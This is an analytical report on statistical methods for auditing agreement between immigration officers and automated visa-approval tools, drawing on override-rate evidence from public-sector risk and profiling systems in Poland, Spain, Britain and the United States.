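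In the visitor-visa pilot, officers review the sampled files while the applications are still open. They can stop a wrong approval before IRCC issues the visa, and they know a real applicant is waiting for a decision, so they probably take as much care as usual.

Random selection places a burden on the applicants it picks. They lose the faster eligibility assessment and face a closer look than other applicants with equally simple files. At a 99.5% agreement rate, officers would find about 27 of the 5,500 sampled applicants ineligible. They would also reject about 250 of the other 49,500 approved applicants if they reviewed them, but those applicants keep their approval because nobody checks. Random selection at least spreads the burden even-handedly, but the agency should consider that burden before it decides how large a sample it needs, and especially before it lets a single officer's disagreement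 lead to a refusal.

Reviewing files after the decision delays no one. The agency can also use closed files for experiments that would be unfair to live applicants, such as showing the same file to some officers with the software's finding and to others without it. But a closed file contains the outcome, so the agency has to copy it and remove everything the first officer added. The reviewers also know that nothing depends on their answers, and any wrong approval they find has already gone through. For routine monitoring, the live sample seems better.

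### Ordinary officers or a specialist unit

IRCC uses visa officers for the visitor-visa check and processing staff for the working-holiday check. Using ordinary staff suits a check of whether officers would have approved the same files on their own, because the answer depends on how officers actually work, including when they are busy. Ordinary officers are also easier to keep blind, since sampled files can be mixed in with their usual work.

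A specialist unit would have more time for each file and would probably catch more errors, but its disagreement rate would measure something different. If it disagrees with 2% of approvals and ordinary officers disagree with 0.5%, the difference may come from how closely each group looked, and removing the software would not make ordinary officers catch the extra errors. A unit that only does quality checks is also hard to keep blind, unless the agency gives it plenty of files that the software did not approve.

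Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board (IRB), the tribunal that hears refugee claims and immigration appeals, has outsiders assess its decisions. For the IRB's *Quality performance in the Immigration Division 2024*, Paul Daly, who holds a chair in administrative law at the University of Ottawa, assessed 70 cases against 27 indicators. The board chose the cases in proportion to its caseload by region and language. For its *Quality Performance in the Immigration Appeal Division 2024* (2025), the board used two independent reviewers to make the assessment neutral and consistent.

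These reviewers grade how someone else handled a case, which takes expertise that ordinary officers may lack. They are too few to monitor thousands of automatic approvals, and the IRB says its Immigration Division study was never meant to generate statistics. For eligibility approvals, they would be more useful for judging the files where the officer's decision differs from the software's assessment.

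Ordinary officers don't always agree with each other, and the agency can measure how often they do by sending some of the sampled files to two officers separately, without telling either about the other. IRCC does check its officers' decisions, but an official told MPs, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that these checks are annual, whereas the department samples the visitor-visa model's approvals daily. Without a figure for agreement between officers on the same kind of file, it is hard to say how good 99.5% agreement with the model is. If two officers agree on 99.9% of Tier 1 files, the model is making decisions that most officers would not. If they agree on only 99%, the model's disagreements with officers may be little more than the ordinary differences between officers.

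## Calculating the agreement rate and its uncertainty

If officers disagree with the software on *x* of *n* compared files, the disagreement rate is *p* = *x*/*n* and the agreement rate is 1 − *p*.

In an illustrative case with round numbers close to those of the visitor-visa pilot, the software approves 55,000 applicants. Officers review a random 5,500 of them blind and agree with 99.5% of those approvals, so they disagree with about 28.

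The agency also has to decide how to count files that never reach a finding because the applicant withdraws or the officer asks for another document. Suppose another 60 of the 5,500 files end this way. If the agency leaves them out, the disagreement rate is still 0.5%, but if officers would have rejected all 60, it would be 1.6%. The agency should therefore report the number of unresolved files alongside the rate.

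### The margin of error

A different random sample might have contained 20 disagreements, or 35. A 95% confidence interval allows for this. It is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. The simplest version is the Wald interval:

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 28 disagreements in 5,500 files, the margin is 0.19 percentage points and the interval runs from 0.32% to 0.70%. Applied to the 49,500 approvals that nobody reviewed, this means officers would have disputed somewhere between 160 and 345 of them. (Disputed, not necessarily wrong.)

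The Wald interval is unreliable when the sample is small or the event is rare, as *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) points out, and disagreements are rare. The Wilson interval does better. With *z* = 1.96, it is:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For the same data, the Wilson interval runs from 0.35% to 0.73%, or about 175 to 365 of the unreviewed approvals. The difference from the Wald interval is small here, but it grows when there are only a few disagreements. If officers reject 3 of 100 files approved by one rule, the Wald interval runs from −0.3% to 6.3%, which includes impossible negative rates, while the Wilson interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5%.

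Analysts may well use the Wald interval anyway, because few introductory textbooks teach the alternative, according to *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025). Statisticians don't fully agree on the best replacement. *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021) assesses 55 methods and recommends the mid-P variant of the Clopper-Pearson interval for nearly every purpose. For monitoring eligibility approvals, Wilson and mid-P should both be good enough, provided the agency says which one it used and doesn't switch when the results look bad.

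The margin of 0.19 points is more than a third of the rate. Officers would have to review about 76,000 files to reduce it to a tenth of the rate, which would take about twenty years at the pilot's pace of ten or so a day.

Both formulas also assume that each file is an independent draw, which is doubtful when each officer reviews many files. Ten officers who review 550 files each will differ in strictness, so disagreements will cluster by officer. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of files per officer and *ρ* measures how similar one officer's results are. Even if *ρ* is only 0.01, the 5,500 files carry about as much information as 850 independent ones, and the margin grows from 0.19 to nearly 0.5 points. An agency can reduce the problem by spreading the sample over many officers. It should also check each officer's results separately,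 because 20 of the 28 disagreements could come from one person.

### When there are no disagreements

If officers disagree with the software on none of the files, the Wald interval runs from zero to zero, even though the sample does not prove the software perfect. A better approach is to find the highest true disagreement rate that would still leave a reasonable chance of seeing no disagreements. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no disagreements in *n* files is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

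With 5,500 clean files, the true disagreement rate is probably below 0.055%. With 20 clean files, the upper limit is 15% by the approximation and 14% by the exact calculation. So when an agency reports "100% agreement" for a nationality with 20 sampled files, officers might still reject one in seven approvals for that nationality.

(The 14% is a one-sided limit. A two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval would put it at 17%. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) examines samples of exactly this size and finds Clopper-Pearson noticeably cautious, whereas methods such as Wilson's sometimes fall short of the confidence they claim.)

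By the same calculation, an agency needs 299 files in a row without a disagreement to be 95% confident that agreement is at least 99%. If the true agreement rate were 99.5%, this would happen only about 22% of the time. The agency should therefore use a larger sample and allow for a few disagreements, instead of waiting for a sample with none.

### How many files it takes to notice a change

Suppose the disagreement rate has been 0.5% for a long time and the agency wants to know if it rises to 1%. It has to choose how often it will accept a false alarm and how likely it wants to be to notice a real rise, which statisticians call power. With a conventional two-sided 5% test and 80% power, the number of files is:

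*n* = [1.96√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

Here *p*₀ is the old rate, 0.5%, and *p*₁ is the new one, 1%. The answer is about 2,000 files, in which the agency would expect 10 disagreements at the old rate and 20 at the new rate. If it treats 17 or more disagreements as an alarm, it will raise a false alarm about one time in forty and detect a real doubling nearly four times in five.

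At ten files a day, collecting 2,000 files takes more than six months. With a 10% sample, the software would approve another 18,000 applicants in that time without anyone checking them. The doubled rate would add about 90 approvals that an officer would have disputed.

The calculation also treats the old rate as known. If the agency must estimate it from an earlier sample, it needs about 4,700 files from each period. Large changes are much easier to detect. If a miscoded rule pushed disagreement to 3%, about 150 files, or roughly two weeks' work, would usually be enough to detect it. So a sample the size of the pilot's is good for detecting breakdowns but slow to detect gradual decline.

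### Why Cohen's kappa comes out at zero

An analyst who worries that 99.5% partly reflects chance may turn to Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement expected if both raters had decided independently at their usual approval rates, *p*ₑ:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two officers each approve 80% of applications. By chance alone, they would both approve 64% and both reject 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

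Kappa cannot measure agreement on a sample made up only of files the software approved. The software's approval rate in that sample is 100%. Let *a* be the share that officers approve. Expected agreement is then 1 × *a* + 0 × (1 − *a*), which is *a*. Officers agree with the software exactly when they approve, so observed agreement is also *a*. The numerator of kappa, observed minus expected agreement, is therefore zero, and kappa is zero whether officers agree with 99.5% of the approvals or 50%. If they agree with all of them, kappa is 0/0, which is undefined.

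In *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting*, Kunz, Giezendanner and colleagues (2026) distinguish reliability (how well raters tell people apart) from agreement (how close their ratings are). Kappa is closer to a measure of reliability. When the software has given every applicant in the sample the same answer, it has drawn no distinction between applicants for officers to confirm.

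Adding files that the software did not approve gives kappa a value, but a misleading one. Suppose the agency adds 5,500 such files and officers approve 70% of them. If the analyst codes "not approved" as "ineligible", kappa for the combined sample is 0.29, which most textbooks would call weak agreement. This low value does not indicate a problem, because IRCC's tools make no negative findings for officers to contradict.

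### Officers' ordinary approval rate

The agreement rate in such a sample is the share of the software's approvals that officers also approve. A natural comparison is the share of applications officers approve when software played no part in selecting them.

If officers approve 80% of all visitors, a tool that selected applicants at random would have 80% agreement. A tool with 99.5% agreement has reduced the share that officers would reject from 20% to 0.5%, so it is clearly good at selecting applicants whom officers approve. This comparison is roughly the correction for chance that the analyst wanted from kappa.

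For a harder comparison that uses only similar files, the agency could apply the current rules to applications that officers decided before the software existed, and calculate the percentage of matching applicants they approved. If that was also 99.5%, the high agreement mostly reflects how officers already treated these applicants.

### How often two officers would agree

A more useful baseline is how often two officers agree when they review the same files separately. Let *r* be the share of the software's approvals that an officer rejects, and *s* the chance that a second officer also rejects a file the first one rejected. Among the files the software approved, officers disagree with the software on a share *r* and with each other on a share 2*r*(1 − *s*).

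With *r* at 0.5%, the results depend heavily on *s*:

| Chance that the second officer also rejects | Officer and software disagree | Two officers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The top row suggests individual mistakes or differences in judgment, while the bottom row suggests that the software approves people most officers would turn down.

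In the top row, officers disagree with the software half as often as they disagree with each other. Marking every file in the sample "eligible" would have produced an equally low disagreement rate, so this result can't show that the software is more consistent than a human officer or that it assesses individual applicants well.

Estimating *s* from the 28 disputed files is cheaper than reviewing all 5,500 files twice. The disputed files go to a second officer, mixed with files on which the first officer and the software agreed. If the second officer rejects 14 of the 28, *s* is 50%, with a 95% interval from about 33% to 67%. This interval is wide, but it rules out the top and bottom rows of the table.

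### What studies of officers have found

No public figure appears to exist for how often officers agree with each other on routine visitor visas. The nearest evidence comes from asylum and disability claims, which are much harder to decide.

Mascini's *Explaining Inequality in the Implementation of Asylum Law* describes an experiment from autumn 2002 in which 98 Dutch caseworkers assessed the same fictitious application from an unaccompanied minor from Chechnya. After reading the interview reports, 38.8% would have refused asylum, 13.3% would have granted it and 48.0% would have postponed the decision to obtain or verify information. Two caseworkers picked at random would have given the same answer about 39% of the time. This rose to about 51% after they read corrections to the reports, mainly because more of them chose to postpone.

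These figures exaggerate ordinary disagreement, for reasons Mascini acknowledges. He built the case around parts of asylum policy that leave room for discretion, and he asked caseworkers not to consult colleagues, which they would normally do. Agreement on whether a returning tourist qualifies for a visa should be well above 39%.

His explanations are still useful for designing a baseline. Caseworkers who felt more work pressure were more willing to decide on the information they had, and those who preferred a lenient policy granted more often. An agency should therefore measure officer-to-officer agreement under normal workloads, with a broad mix of officers. Two colleagues with the same outlook and plenty of time may agree more often than two officers picked at random.

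More recent evidence comes from Sweden. According to EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency, the Swedish Migration Agency reviewed about 1,500 cases from 2024 and 2025 and considered about 83% correctly assessed throughout the process. This compares reviewers with the original officers, not two officers deciding independently. The remaining 17% is not the share of wrong decisions, because an error during the process may not have changed the outcome.

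Uppsala University's *Does it matter which Migration Agency official handles or decides an asylum case?* (2026) reports on a separate study of about 55,000 first-time Swedish asylum applications and 814 officials from 2020 to 2023. The researchers found no significant difference in grant rates by officials' gender, legal training or experience. This is reassuring about those characteristics, but it doesn't provide an agreement rate, because two groups of officials could each grant half of the same cases and still disagree about which ones to grant.

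Disability assessment offers the closest thing to a controlled test of repeat decisions. In the Swiss studies that Kunz and colleagues analyse, four psychiatrists independently assessed each claimant, one by interview and the others by watching the video. Forty psychiatrists produced 280 assessments. Even when they gave the same overall score for functional limitations, their estimates of remaining work capacity ranged from 5% to 100%. A second round with more intensive training improved agreement on work capacity by about 20%, but the researchers still considered agreement unacceptably low.

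The psychiatrists were medical experts, not benefits officers, and residual work capacity is far less clear-cut than whether a visitor has travelled to Canada before. Together, the studies show that agreement between human decision-makers depends heavily on the kind of file, so an agency can't use a figure from asylum or disability cases as its baseline for visitor visas and has to measure its own.

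### How an overall rate hides a bad result

The 28 disagreements in the illustrative sample could be distributed like this:

| Nationality | Files | Disagreements | Disagreement rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 16 | 0.3% | 0.2% to 0.5% |
| B | 380 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.9% |
| C | 100 | 10 | 10% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| D | 20 | 0 | 0% | At most 14% |
| All | 5,500 | 28 | 0.5% | 0.35% to 0.73% |

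Overall agreement is 99.5%, but officers would reject one in ten approved applicants from country C. The agency could not see this from the overall rate, because C supplies less than 2% of the files. Country D has the lowest disagreement rate in the table, but the evidence for it is the weakest, and the true rate could be as high as C's.

This matters more for IRCC now than during the pilot, because its third visitor-visa model covers so many countries that a random sample will include only a few files from some nationalities.

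Small groups can still reveal large differences. Human Rights First's *USCIS records reveal systemic disparities in asylum decisions* notes that the Houston office granted none of the 14 Nicaraguan asylum applications it decided in fiscal year 2020, against a national average of 44%. If each application had had a 44% chance, the probability of 14 refusals would have been about one in 3,000. This result is hard to attribute to chance, although the Houston cases may have been weaker or related to one another. A sample of 14 cases is too small, however, to distinguish a disagreement rate of 0.5% from one of 1%.

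### Checking many groups without false alarms

The more groups an agency checks, the more likely it is that one will look bad by chance. Suppose it samples 100 files from each of 40 nationalities, and the true disagreement rate is 0.5% for all of them. It investigates any nationality with three or more disagreements. Each nationality has a 1.4% chance of reaching three, so the chance that at least one will is 43%.

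The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of groups. Here it would raise the threshold from three disagreements to five. The higher threshold nearly eliminates false alarms but also makes the agency much less likely to notice a nationality where officers really do reject 3% of approvals.

A second sample works better. After three disagreements, the agency draws 300 new files from that nationality and raises an alarm only if those files contain five or more disagreements.

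| Method | Chance of any false alarm among 40 sound groups | Chance of catching a group with 3% disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at three disagreements | 43% | 58% |
| Alarm at five disagreements | Under 1% | 18% |
| Three, then five or more in 300 fresh files | About 1% | 55% |

The second sample must contain only new files. Counting the original three disagreements again would carry the bad luck from the first sample into the second. If there aren't 300 more approvals for that nationality, the agency may have to combine files from several months.

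The agency should also choose its groups before looking at the results. Nationality, office, rule and model version are sensible choices, but each should have its own table, because crossing 40 nationalities with five rules creates 200 groups, most of them nearly empty. Readers need the number of files, the number of disagreements and the interval for every group.

Breaking down the disagreement rate by rule is probably most useful, since a high rate for one rule shows staff what they need to correct. Breaking it down by model version also matters because pooling old results with new ones can hide a bad update for months. If a model with 0.5% disagreement over 5,500 reviewed files is replaced by one with 3% disagreement, the combined rate after another 500 files is still only about 0.7%.

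Comparisons between **offices** are harder to interpret. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Continues to Depend on the Judge Assigned*, from a US research organisation that analyses immigration court records, warns against comparing judges on different courts, because the mix of cases and applicants' access to lawyers vary from court to court. Comparisons between visa offices have the same problem. McEvenue and Mann also describe IRCC as moving towards sharing decisions across its processing network, so the office that reviews a file may not be the one in the applicant's region. The agency should record both offices. To compare offices fairly, it should assign sampled files to them at random.

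The agency needs to compare each nationality's results with officers' usual approval rate for similar applicants from that country. IRCC's *Acceptance and Refusal Rates of Students from Africa vs. International Students* (2022) attributes high refusals partly to economic incentives to migrate and non-genuine study applications. If officers have always rejected 2% of similar applicants from a country, a 2% disagreement rate there doesn't mean the software has got worse. But those past rejections may have been unfair, and this comparison wouldn't reveal that.

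## What override rates in working systems show

A low override rate can come from accurate software or deferential officers. Several agencies have for years let officials see and change a system's output, and in at least one case researchers found out why staff made so few changes.

Most of these systems score risk or need rather than approve eligibility. They estimate, for example, how likely a prisoner is to reoffend or how far an unemployed person is from finding work, and some of their outputs can lead to detention or loss of support. Their override rates are therefore poor benchmarks for IRCC's approval tools. The effects of forms, workloads and supervisors on those rates are more likely to apply to IRCC.

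### Poland's profiling of unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles. Those in profile II could apply for the widest range of programmes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that roughly a third were in profile III, which shut them out of the regular programmes and offered very little in exchange, and that they could not appeal.

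The profile came from a form with 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers, such as age and education, from existing records, and a counsellor chose the other sixteen from fixed lists during an interview. According to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025), the software then gave each answer, or combination of answers, between 0 and 8 points and added these into two totals, one for "distance from the labour market" and one for readiness to enter it. It multiplied the totals by coefficients, compared the result with fixed cut-offs and recommended a profile. The counsellor saw the recommendation but not the formula, and could accept or change it.

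Counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, according to ministry data that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, in *Time to Question if We Should*, give the equivalent figure of 99.4% acceptance, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* puts overrides at just under 1 in 100, from early statistics. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, in the most recent account, give a vaguer figure for corrections, "below 4 per cent", which they take from Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022).

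These figures are compatible, since 0.58% is below 4%. The lower figure comes from a 2015 ministry document, while the 2022 study also used ministry evaluations of data up to the third quarter of 2016. Perhaps counsellors changed more profiles after the first year. Even at 4%, they would have accepted 24 of every 25 profiles.

### What it cost a counsellor to disagree

Counsellors could accept a profile without explanation, but they had to type a justification to change one. When they made a change, the software also warned them that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system", and the ministry could see every change.

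Counsellors also had very little time. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and 69% of interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less, which allows at most 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. There were 234 unemployed people for every counsellor in 2014. If a justification took five minutes to write, changing a profile would roughly double the time the counsellor spent on that person. AlgorithmWatch says lack of time was the main reason for the low override rate, and that staff also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

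Counsellors accepted the profiles without thinking highly of them. In a government evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Delobelle and colleagues report that staff left profiles unchanged even when they knew the profiles were wrong.

That last finding affects how an agency should respond to a low override rate. A counsellor who examines a case, concludes that the profile is wrong and accepts it anyway is not showing automation bias, because they did examine the case. The result is still over-reliance if the counsellor would have chosen a different profile without the software. Training staff to be more sceptical would not help a counsellor who already doubts the profile, but removing the warning or giving staff more time might.

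### Nobody knew how often the profiles were right

A 99.4% acceptance rate could be a sign of accuracy only if there were some standard for a correct profile. The law required help "appropriate" to each person's needs, but Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had tuned the formula to place 60% of unemployed people in profile II and 20% in each of the others. The formula did not estimate anyone's chances of finding work.

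The ministry later changed the target to 15–70–15 and estimated that this would affect the profiles of more than 10% of unemployed people. If either formula was right about those people, the other was wrong about them, and counsellors who changed 0.58% of profiles, or even 4%, could not have corrected all the errors.

*Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), a statistical review by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable and that the ministry had misapplied a psychometric model. Poland's Supreme Audit Office also judged profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III.

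In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system on procedural grounds, because parliament had not itself set out in statute which personal data the tool could use, and the government abolished profiling the following year. The low override rate had not protected the system or the people it sorted. (It may even have helped the system last, since an official looking only at the acceptance rate would have seen nothing wrong.)

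### Changes that the rate did not count

Counsellors could also disagree by choosing different answers on the form. It listed 22 possible reasons why someone might struggle to take up work, but not homelessness or a criminal record. Counsellors told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska how they dealt with this. Some ticked the nearest answer, so that a homeless person's difficulty became "too much competition". Some looked for a related problem on the list. One approach was to make sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the automatic score.

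Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur confirm that staff sometimes used the answers to influence the result. If a counsellor decides on a profile and then picks answers that produce it, the statistics count this as an acceptance, even though the counsellor determined the result. A low override rate can therefore occur when staff steer the software as well as when they defer to it.

Even when counsellors did not deliberately steer the result, they heavily influenced the assessment they later agreed with. The ministry advised them to keep the answer lists hidden from the unemployed person, so they had to fit open-ended replies into fixed categories. If someone would commute three hours a day only for good pay, for example, the counsellor had to decide whether that counted as willingness to commute. Some counsellors skipped questions when they thought they knew the answer.

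An agency can check for this by keeping every version of the answers. If counsellors often change an answer after seeing the recommended profile, and the profile then changes, those files should be counted with the overrides. The log still won't show when a counsellor knows the form well enough to get the profile they want on the first attempt.

IRCC's approval tools seem less exposed to this problem because applicants supply most of the information. The problem matters more when an official codes an interview or scores a document before the software runs.

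### Risk tools in Spain, Britain and the United States

Spain's police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone reported for partner violence will attack again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, sees the risk level and can raise it but not lower it. Officers keep the automatic level in about 95% of cases, according to the usually quoted figure, which comes from an outside audit by Eticas. Prison staff in Catalonia, who use a tool called RisCanvi to score inmates' risk of reoffending, reportedly depart from its result in 3.2% of cases. Both percentages are second-hand and several years old, so they are best treated as unconfirmed.

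Under VioGén's one-way rule, an officer who thinks the risk level is too high cannot record that and counts as agreeing. The rule may well be sensible, since an officer who wrongly lowers a risk level can leave a victim without protection. But it means the 95% agreement rate includes an unknown number of officers who would have chosen a lower level.

Accuracy is hard to establish for both tools, because officials act on the scores. If the police protect a woman whose case scores as high risk and no attack follows, either the score was too high or the protection worked. If a high score keeps an inmate in prison, the inmate has no chance to show that the score was wrong. IRCC has the same problem with refused visitors, who have no chance to show that the refusal was wrong.

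The UK Home Office's IPIC tool (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) recommends cases for officials to act on. Officials have to write an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, according to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained. This is the same imbalance as in Poland, and it would affect any rejection rate from IPIC.

The American case shows how agreement can change even when officers' decisions do not. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses its Risk Classification Assessment to help decide whether to detain people. The tool considers whether someone is likely to abscond or is a danger to the public. It could originally recommend either detention or release, and officers could override the recommendation. Reuters reported in 2018 that ICE had changed the tool in 2017 so that it no longer recommended release.

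In an invented example, the original tool recommends detention for 70 of 100 people and release for the other 30. Officers detain all 70 and also 20 of the 30, so they agree with the tool in 80% of cases. The agency then removes the option to recommend release, so the tool recommends detention for everyone. The officers make the same decisions as before, detaining 90 people, but their agreement with the tool rises to 90%.

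| | Original tool | Altered tool |
|---|---|---|
| Tool recommends detention | 70 | 100 |
| Officers detain | 90 | 90 |
| Officers agree with the tool | 80 | 90 |
| Overrides towards detention | 20 | 0 |
| Overrides towards release | 0 | 10 |

The alteration also changes which decisions require extra work. If departing from the tool takes a written reason or a supervisor's consent, officers previously needed this to detain 20 people against its recommendation, but now need it to release anyone. Some officers may stop making the effort, which would push agreement above 90% and keep people in detention whom they would previously have released.

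An agency should record which version of the tool produced each output, and report overrides in each direction separately. When agreement rises after an update, the agency can run the old version on the new files. If officers' decisions match the old version as often as they did before, the rise came from the change to the tool rather than a change in how officers decide.

### Why officials change so little, or so much

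Researchers disagree about how much the limits of human attention explain low override rates. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for human oversight and argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do what those policies require. On this view, an agency that relies on officers to catch the software's mistakes has a false sense of security.

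*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) describes a laboratory experiment in which participants had to spot faulty recommendations from a system that had previously worked well. All of them were complacent to some extent, because they did not check enough of the available information. An officer who has seen thousands of sound approvals is in a similar position.

Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research has concentrated on these cognitive limits and neglected the setting in which staff work. She uses the Polish case to identify four kinds of influence on oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish evidence seems to favour her, because some counsellors noticed errors and still let them stand, which limited attention cannot explain. But it doesn't refute Green's conclusion that oversight fails, since it failed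 in Poland too. The disagreement matters mainly for the remedy. If officers can't spot errors, an agency has to catch them some other way, but if officers spot errors and don't report them, it can start by making reporting easier.

Workload alone can produce a low override rate. Adensamer and colleagues point out that agencies often expect staff to decide faster once a system is in place, while still holding them responsible for the decisions. An officer with fifteen seconds for each question may have no particular trust in the software and no fear of a supervisor, but still agree with the system because there is no time to reach a different answer.

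High override rates also have several possible explanations. The software may be inaccurate, or officers may dislike it. Adensamer and colleagues cite a study of American courts and web newsrooms in which managers praised new algorithmic tools while employees avoided using them where they could. Officers may also have information that the software lacks. For example, staff at a visa office might override a series of recommended approvals because they know that the employer named in the applicants' letters closed last year. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff appear to have departed from a risk score more often when it was wrong.

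Suppose two offices each overturn 50 of 1,000 automated approvals, and a senior panel reviews the overturned cases. The panel agrees with the officers on 45 cases at the first office and five at the second. Both offices have a 5% override rate, but the first is catching errors and the second is mostly turning down eligible people. An agency that set a target for overrides, to show that its officers were paying attention, would reward both equally.

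### How often officers follow human screeners

Canadian immigration officers also receive recommendations from people. When an application raises a possible security concern, IRCC can refer it to the Canada Border Services Agency, whose analysts recommend whether to treat the applicant as admissible, but the IRCC officer makes the decision. How officers respond to these recommendations gives some idea of what overriding looks like when no software is involved.

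Officers appear to override non-favourable recommendations often. The Canada Border Services Agency's *Evaluation of the Immigration National Security Screening Program* (2023) covers 7,673 such recommendations from fiscal years 2014–15 to 2018–19. By June 2020, IRCC had decided 7,141 of these cases and approved 3,314 of the applicants, or 46%.

The agency tracked the reasons for 2,277 of these approvals, and IRCC disagreed with the analyst's finding in only 177 of them, or 8%. In about four out of five of the tracked cases, the applicant had a public policy exemption, which rests on a letter from a federal body, usually one other than IRCC, stating that the visit is in the national interest. An officer can fully accept the analyst's finding and still approve such a visit, for instance when an inadmissible foreign official is coming to Canada for talks.

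If the tracked cases are typical, IRCC disagreed with the analysts in about 260 of the 3,314 approvals, or 3.6% of all decided cases with a non-favourable recommendation. The override rate is therefore 46% if "override" means a different outcome and about 4% if it means a different opinion. Any agency that publishes an override rate has to say which definition it uses.

Even some of the 4% may not reflect differences of opinion about the applicant. Analysts often rely on classified information that the officer can't disclose. An applicant is entitled to know the concerns and respond to them, so an officer who can't disclose them may feel obliged to issue the visa.

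Disagreeing takes effort here too, because an officer is supposed to consult the border agency before deciding against a recommendation, and the agency in turn consults the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. In a survey of officers at overseas missions, 89% had disagreed with a non-favourable result at some point. When asked what they would do in that situation, 46% gave answers in line with the official procedure and 23% said they would ask IRCC headquarters for guidance. Yet IRCC overruled few recommendations. The consultation may have changed some officers' minds, and others may have decided that consulting wasn't worth the trouble.

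Only 73% of the officers thought the analysts' justifications matched their own knowledge of local conditions always or most of the time, and 30% found the reasons clear only sometimes, rarely or never. The rate of disagreement can be low despite this much dissatisfaction, whether the recommendation comes from software or from a colleague.

Managers at the border agency nevertheless took the low number of disagreements as a sign that the recommendations were legally defensible. Agencies draw much the same inference from agreement with software, and it has the same weakness.

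None of the applicants whom officers approved against an analyst's advice later faced enforcement action on security grounds. This is mildly reassuring about the officers' judgment, but with only 177 tracked cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7% by the rule of three. The agency also warns that enforcement actions don't capture every risk, such as business espionage.

Analysts closed another 14,290 referrals as inconclusive, and IRCC approved 81% of those applicants. Some managers and analysts think an inconclusive result should serve as a warning. Officers generally can't refuse someone without specific information, so for them the result is closer to no recommendation. Counting these approvals as either agreement or overrides would make little sense. The same goes for files that IRCC's software passes to an officer without approving them.

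None of this gives a benchmark for automated approvals, because non-favourable recommendations are among the hardest cases in the system and the software approves the easiest. Such recommendations made up under 2% of the nearly half a million referrals the agency processed. To find out whether officers defer more to software than to colleagues, IRCC would have to give officers the same advice on similar files and vary only the source.

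### Signs to read beside the rate

The override rate has many possible causes, so an agency needs other information to determine which ones apply. It can get most of this information from logs it probably already keeps.

| If the rate is low because... | the agency would expect to see... |
|---|---|
| the software is accurate | officers opening the evidence, and few errors when someone else reviews the accepted files |
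| officers defer to it | little reading, even on quiet days and difficult files |
| officers have too much work | less reading and fewer overrides as the day's volume rises |
| the form penalises disagreement | normal reading, complaints in staff surveys, and more overrides when the agency drops the written justification |

**Time per file** is the easiest measure to collect. In Poland, it was enough to show that many interviews could not have been the thorough diagnosis the ministry described. It is less useful for simple applications, where an experienced officer may need only a minute. The agency should compare the time officers spend on similar files with and without the software's finding, and look at the spread of times as well as the average. An average of five minutes could mean that every file took five minutes, or that half took one minute and half took nine. Recorded time can also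 overstate the work done, for example when an officer leaves a file open during lunch.

Logs of which documents an officer opened are harder to misread, at least when they show that a document was not opened. If an officer accepts a finding that an applicant can afford the trip but never opens the bank statement, the officer has not checked the finding. Opening the statement doesn't prove that the officer read it, and officers will open more documents once they know that the agency counts clicks. These logs are better used to study the process than to rank individuals. The agency also has to allow for its own instructions. For example, an IRCC officer who doesn't open the financial documents on a Tier 1 visitor file is doing what the department asked.

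The reasons officers give can show whether their overrides come from evidence or habit. A useful reason names something in the file and explains why it changes the result. "Applicant is homeless; no matching answer on the form" would have shown the Polish ministry what was wrong with its questionnaire, while "profile not suitable" would not. In 2014 the ministry analysed counsellors' reasons for changing profiles, but it had reasons only for the changes, which by its own figures were under 1% of cases. An agency can fill this gap by also requiring a one-sentence explanation for acceptances in a random sample of files. Accepting and overriding would then take the same effort on those files, and if overrides are more common among them, the form has been discouraging disagreement on the rest.

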